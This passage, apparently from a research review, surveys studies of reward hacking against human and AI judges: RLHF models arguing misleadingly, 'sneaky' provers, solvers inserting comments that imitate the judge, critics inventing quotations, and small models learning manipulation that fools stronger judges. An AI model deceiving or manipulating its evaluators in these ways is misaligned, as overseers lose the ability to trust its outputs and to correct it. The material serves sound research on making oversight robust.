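The judges were no less careful after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). But training had made the wrong answers harder to catch. The model had sometimes contradicted itself before training, but now it argued consistently for one answer and chose or invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were more tangled, so judges relied on tests instead of reading the code.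 One wrong program passed all four tests its judge wrote but only 27% of the official ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, but people's approval of their answers rose only slightly or fell. False acceptance increased much less than it did with the models trained on flawed rewards. People often found the explanations for the reading answers unconvincing, since the reward had not depended on them. These results suggest that the flawed rewards taught the other models to mislead. The study did not vary the judges' ability, so the results don't show how well more competent judges would have resisted.

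In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. They argue that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of the reported effect. During training, the model saw only the opening of each text, which by their estimate was not enough to answer about 88% of the questions. The predictors that supplied the reward were given none of the text, so they had no way to identify correct answers, and training could reward the model only for sounding right.

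Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with the full text, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and revised instructions for the predictor. Accuracy rose above 70% instead of staying near 50%. They did not rerun the part with human judges. For the programming tasks, they found that the setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the text from the predictors to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

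The reading results therefore show more about what happens when the training judge can't see the evidence than about what RLHF usually does. They are still relevant to persuasion, because the people who gave the final verdicts had the text, yet the model's arguments misled them more often after it was trained to please a judge without the text.

### Answers that are easier to check

Training can also make answers easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, began by training a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family solely to solve school mathematics problems correctly. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

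The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. On each problem they told the large model to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earned a reward for right solutions that convinced the checker, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that did. If *V* is the checker's score for a solution minus its average score for the group, the reward was

- *V*, if *V* was positive and the solution fitted the role
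- −*V*, if *V* was positive and the solution did not fit the role
- −1, if *V* was zero or negative

In each round, they trained a new checker on a mix of solutions, including those from previous rounds, labeled using an answer key. The checker could therefore learn from the tricks that had fooled earlier checkers.

Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people checked them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as easy to check as the untrained model's solutions and correct much more often, though not as often as solutions from the model trained only for correctness. The sneaky model needed more and more training to fool the checker. The flaws in its solutions became subtler and seemed to become harder for people to spot, but the evidence that people found them harder to spot comes from a pilot study with design problems.

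Training worked when the checker had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two models were the same size, the checker did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small checker cannot follow the solutions, and that a model can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker like itself. They also say they may have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

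In separate attacks by models trained only to deceive, larger checkers were harder to fool. After one round of retraining, a checker a hundredth of the large model's size resisted every attack, while a checker a thousandth of the large model's size remained vulnerable for several rounds.

The results favour judges that keep learning, but the researchers needed an answer key to train the checker and to reward the sneaky role. The method therefore does not directly apply to questions that nobody can answer reliably.

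### Judge quality and the capability gap

Without an answer key, developers usually have to rely on a judge that stays the same throughout training. One view is that the result then depends on the capability gap between the model and the judge, as in Engels and colleagues' model of oversight, while another is that it depends on how good the judge is, whatever model it faces. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared these views by training two small models against several judges.

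The models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but no answer key, and answered yes or no without reasoning first. Before training, Wang measured each judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. Wang also fixed each judge's acceptance threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start.

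The table shows 8 of the 12 combinations. At the start, the smaller model solved 33% of a separate set of problems and the larger one solved 61%.

| Judge | Model in training | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 61% |
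| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 55% | 99% | 47% |

Better judges held out better. Some judges accept more wrong answers than others from the start, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the model had used up. If *F*₀ is the false acceptance rate at the start and *F* the later rate, the fooled fraction is

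*h* = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀)

Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. Size predicted *h* poorly across families, since *h* was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo judge.

Yet even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. Its threshold for accepting an answer had not changed, so the increase came from what the models had learned to write. Most of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The models had not found strange strings of symbols that happened to confuse the judge. For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

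Averaged over repeated runs, no combination gained more than four percentage points in accuracy. When Wang repeated the training with an answer key in place of the judge, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges had probably held it back. The smaller model did not clearly improve even with the answer key, so its lack of progress under the best judge can't be attributed to that judge. However, its collapse under the weakest judges can be attributed to them.

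To test the effect of the gap between judge and model, Wang compared two pairings chosen in advance. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, both in size and in measured skill. If the gap determined how quickly *h* reached one half, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long as the 7B judge, but it took about 3.5 times less time. A second comparison gave a similar result.

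These comparisons favour judge quality as the explanation, but Wang could not formally separate it from the gap. The correlation between *h* and the gap was weaker (−0.30), but with only 12 combinations the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. The experiment also used very small models, one type of problem, and two to four runs per combination. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. The experiment therefore hardly tested the situation that most concerns overseers, where the judge is clearly weaker than the model.

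### Judges that reason first

Wang's judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and a judge that reasons might resist persuasion better. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests with no answer key, such as writing an essay. They treated the verdicts of a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. They trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate those verdicts, some with reasoning and some without, and then used these judges to train other models.

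Judges with and without reasoning did about equally well on a fixed set of answers. A 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the large model slightly more than a 4B judge with reasoning did (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But models trained against judges without reasoning eventually earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, while the large model rated them lower and lower. Using a larger judge delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Models trained against judges with reasoning earned high scores from the large model as well.

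An 8B model trained against the 4B reasoning judge learned to manipulate judges instead of doing what users asked. The researchers found this in all of the 100 or so outputs they read, though the scores alone might have led them to conclude that reasoning had solved the problem. The manipulation still fooled the large model after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the specific tactic. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which was made by a different company and played no part in the training. On a standard creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the manipulative outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

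A small model had thus learned to deceive much stronger judges by training against a weak one. The weak judge may have shared the stronger judges' errors because Liu and colleagues had trained it to copy the large model's reasoning, not just its verdicts. When they trained reasoning judges without this step, models learned to fool those judges but not the large one. Copying a stronger judge's reasoning may pass on its weaknesses as well as its skill, which would make the stronger judge a poor check on the weaker one.

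Longer reasoning also led to higher scores from the large model. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens (short pieces of text) before each verdict did better than those that wrote 43 or 200. But the trained models could deceive the large model, so its scores do not show that more reasoning produced better answers.

### Which errors training finds first

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which of its errors a model will exploit. A model can learn to exploit an error only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer the judge gets wrong. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore multiplied how often a model produced each kind of empty or meaningless answer by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product exposure.

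Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge half the time earns about 2.6 rewards per step. A flaw that always fools the judge but appears in only 0.1% of answers earns about 0.26. The model should learn the first flaw sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

Models exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main experiments, which used seven judges. The flaw with the highest exposure took over first in all 12, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often took over first in only six. All 12 involved hard problems, where a rewarded answer has few competitors in its group.

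A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether models would exploit it. One judge was right 97.9% of the time and a closely related one 93.3%, yet models exploited the more accurate judge in all three of its runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one of three. These judges had an answer key, so their errors came from failing to recognise a non-answer rather than from misjudging an argument. The researchers had also taught the models to produce the flawed answers occasionally, because such answers were otherwise too rare for the models to discover in a short run. In a longer run, models might discover them without this training.

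### Which errors a model inherits

Some of a judge's errors affect only the questions it judged, while others change how the trained model answers new ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so a model should answer only if it expects to be right more than half the time.

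When a judge rewarded an isolated wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question. A judge rewarded wrong answers from the model trained to convince it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on the training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Little of the judge's knowledge carried over either, since even training with a grader that knew the right answers improved only about one answer in a hundred on new questions.

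By contrast, a judge's doubts about a whole kind of question did carry over to new questions. The 750 training questions included 12 capitals of former states that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, got right. A strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. On new questions, the model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously got right, while still naming almost all present-day ones. When the researchers prevented it from responding "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had retained most of the answers.

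To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. They used a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. The refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all 12 and 90% when it rejected them.

The judge's strict acceptance threshold caused much of the damage. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the threshold was above 98%. The researchers had raised the threshold because, with the ordinary one, Llama never learned to hold back and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when it trained on the answer key. With the higher threshold, the judge consistently rejected answers it only mildly doubted, and Llama learned that pattern.

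A majority vote of five judges did not help, because they shared the same doubts. The problem also did not show up in overall accuracy or the share of questions refused, since the model refused more questions about former capitals but fewer of other kinds.

These errors made models withhold truths rather than assert falsehoods. But style also carried over to new questions. When a grader favoured long answers, models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A grader's preference for confident or elaborate arguments could carry over in the same way, because a model can adopt a style whether or not it knows the answer.

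### Training a critic as well

Training an opponent alongside the model might protect a judge that has no answer key. Elasky and colleagues tested only critics that had not been trained for the role. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters, but on stories hidden from the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a solver and a critic together on competition-style mathematics problems that the judge could read in full.

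The solver and the critic used the same model, which was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. It voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

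| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver alone, scored by the judge | 72.6% |
| Solver and critic, scored by the judge | 74.7% |
| Solver alone, scored by the answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when the peak has passed and need a method whose accuracy does not decline if they train for too long. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising after the peak while the solver's accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less related to the truth. With a critic, accuracy held up and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

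Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and it did so in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

The researchers also had to restrict the critic. In early experiments its criticisms grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. They solved this with limits of 50 to 150 words and penalties for exceeding them. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

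Even under these limits, the critic became biased against the solver. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later it almost never conceded that a solution was correct, because it received more reward when the solver lost. Some of its objections were to real gaps in the solution, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

### What a weaker judge needs

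To test how much the judge's competence mattered, the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. The solver then learned to exploit the judge faster, with or without a critic. The critic also bluffed more, and with this judge it made up quotations from the solver. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic but no reply. Adding a reply made no difference with the normal judge. An extra round of debate can therefore make up for some loss of competence, at least when the judge can still follow some of the mathematics.

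When the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. The researchers think the solver could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a false answer. Without a critic, this advantage for correct answers did not last, because the solver eventually found ways to win without being right.

In another test, the team used the answer key to train a critic on a fixed set of solutions. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A model able to recognise the truth can't necessarily convince a weaker judge of it. In this case, the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn what would convince it.

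A similar experiment had a less encouraging result. According to the DeepMind team, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. The DeepMind team points out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, and thinks this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting how long it could reason. The DeepMind experiment also used more capable models, harder problems and more thorough training, so comparing the two does not show which difference kept the DeepMind critic useful.
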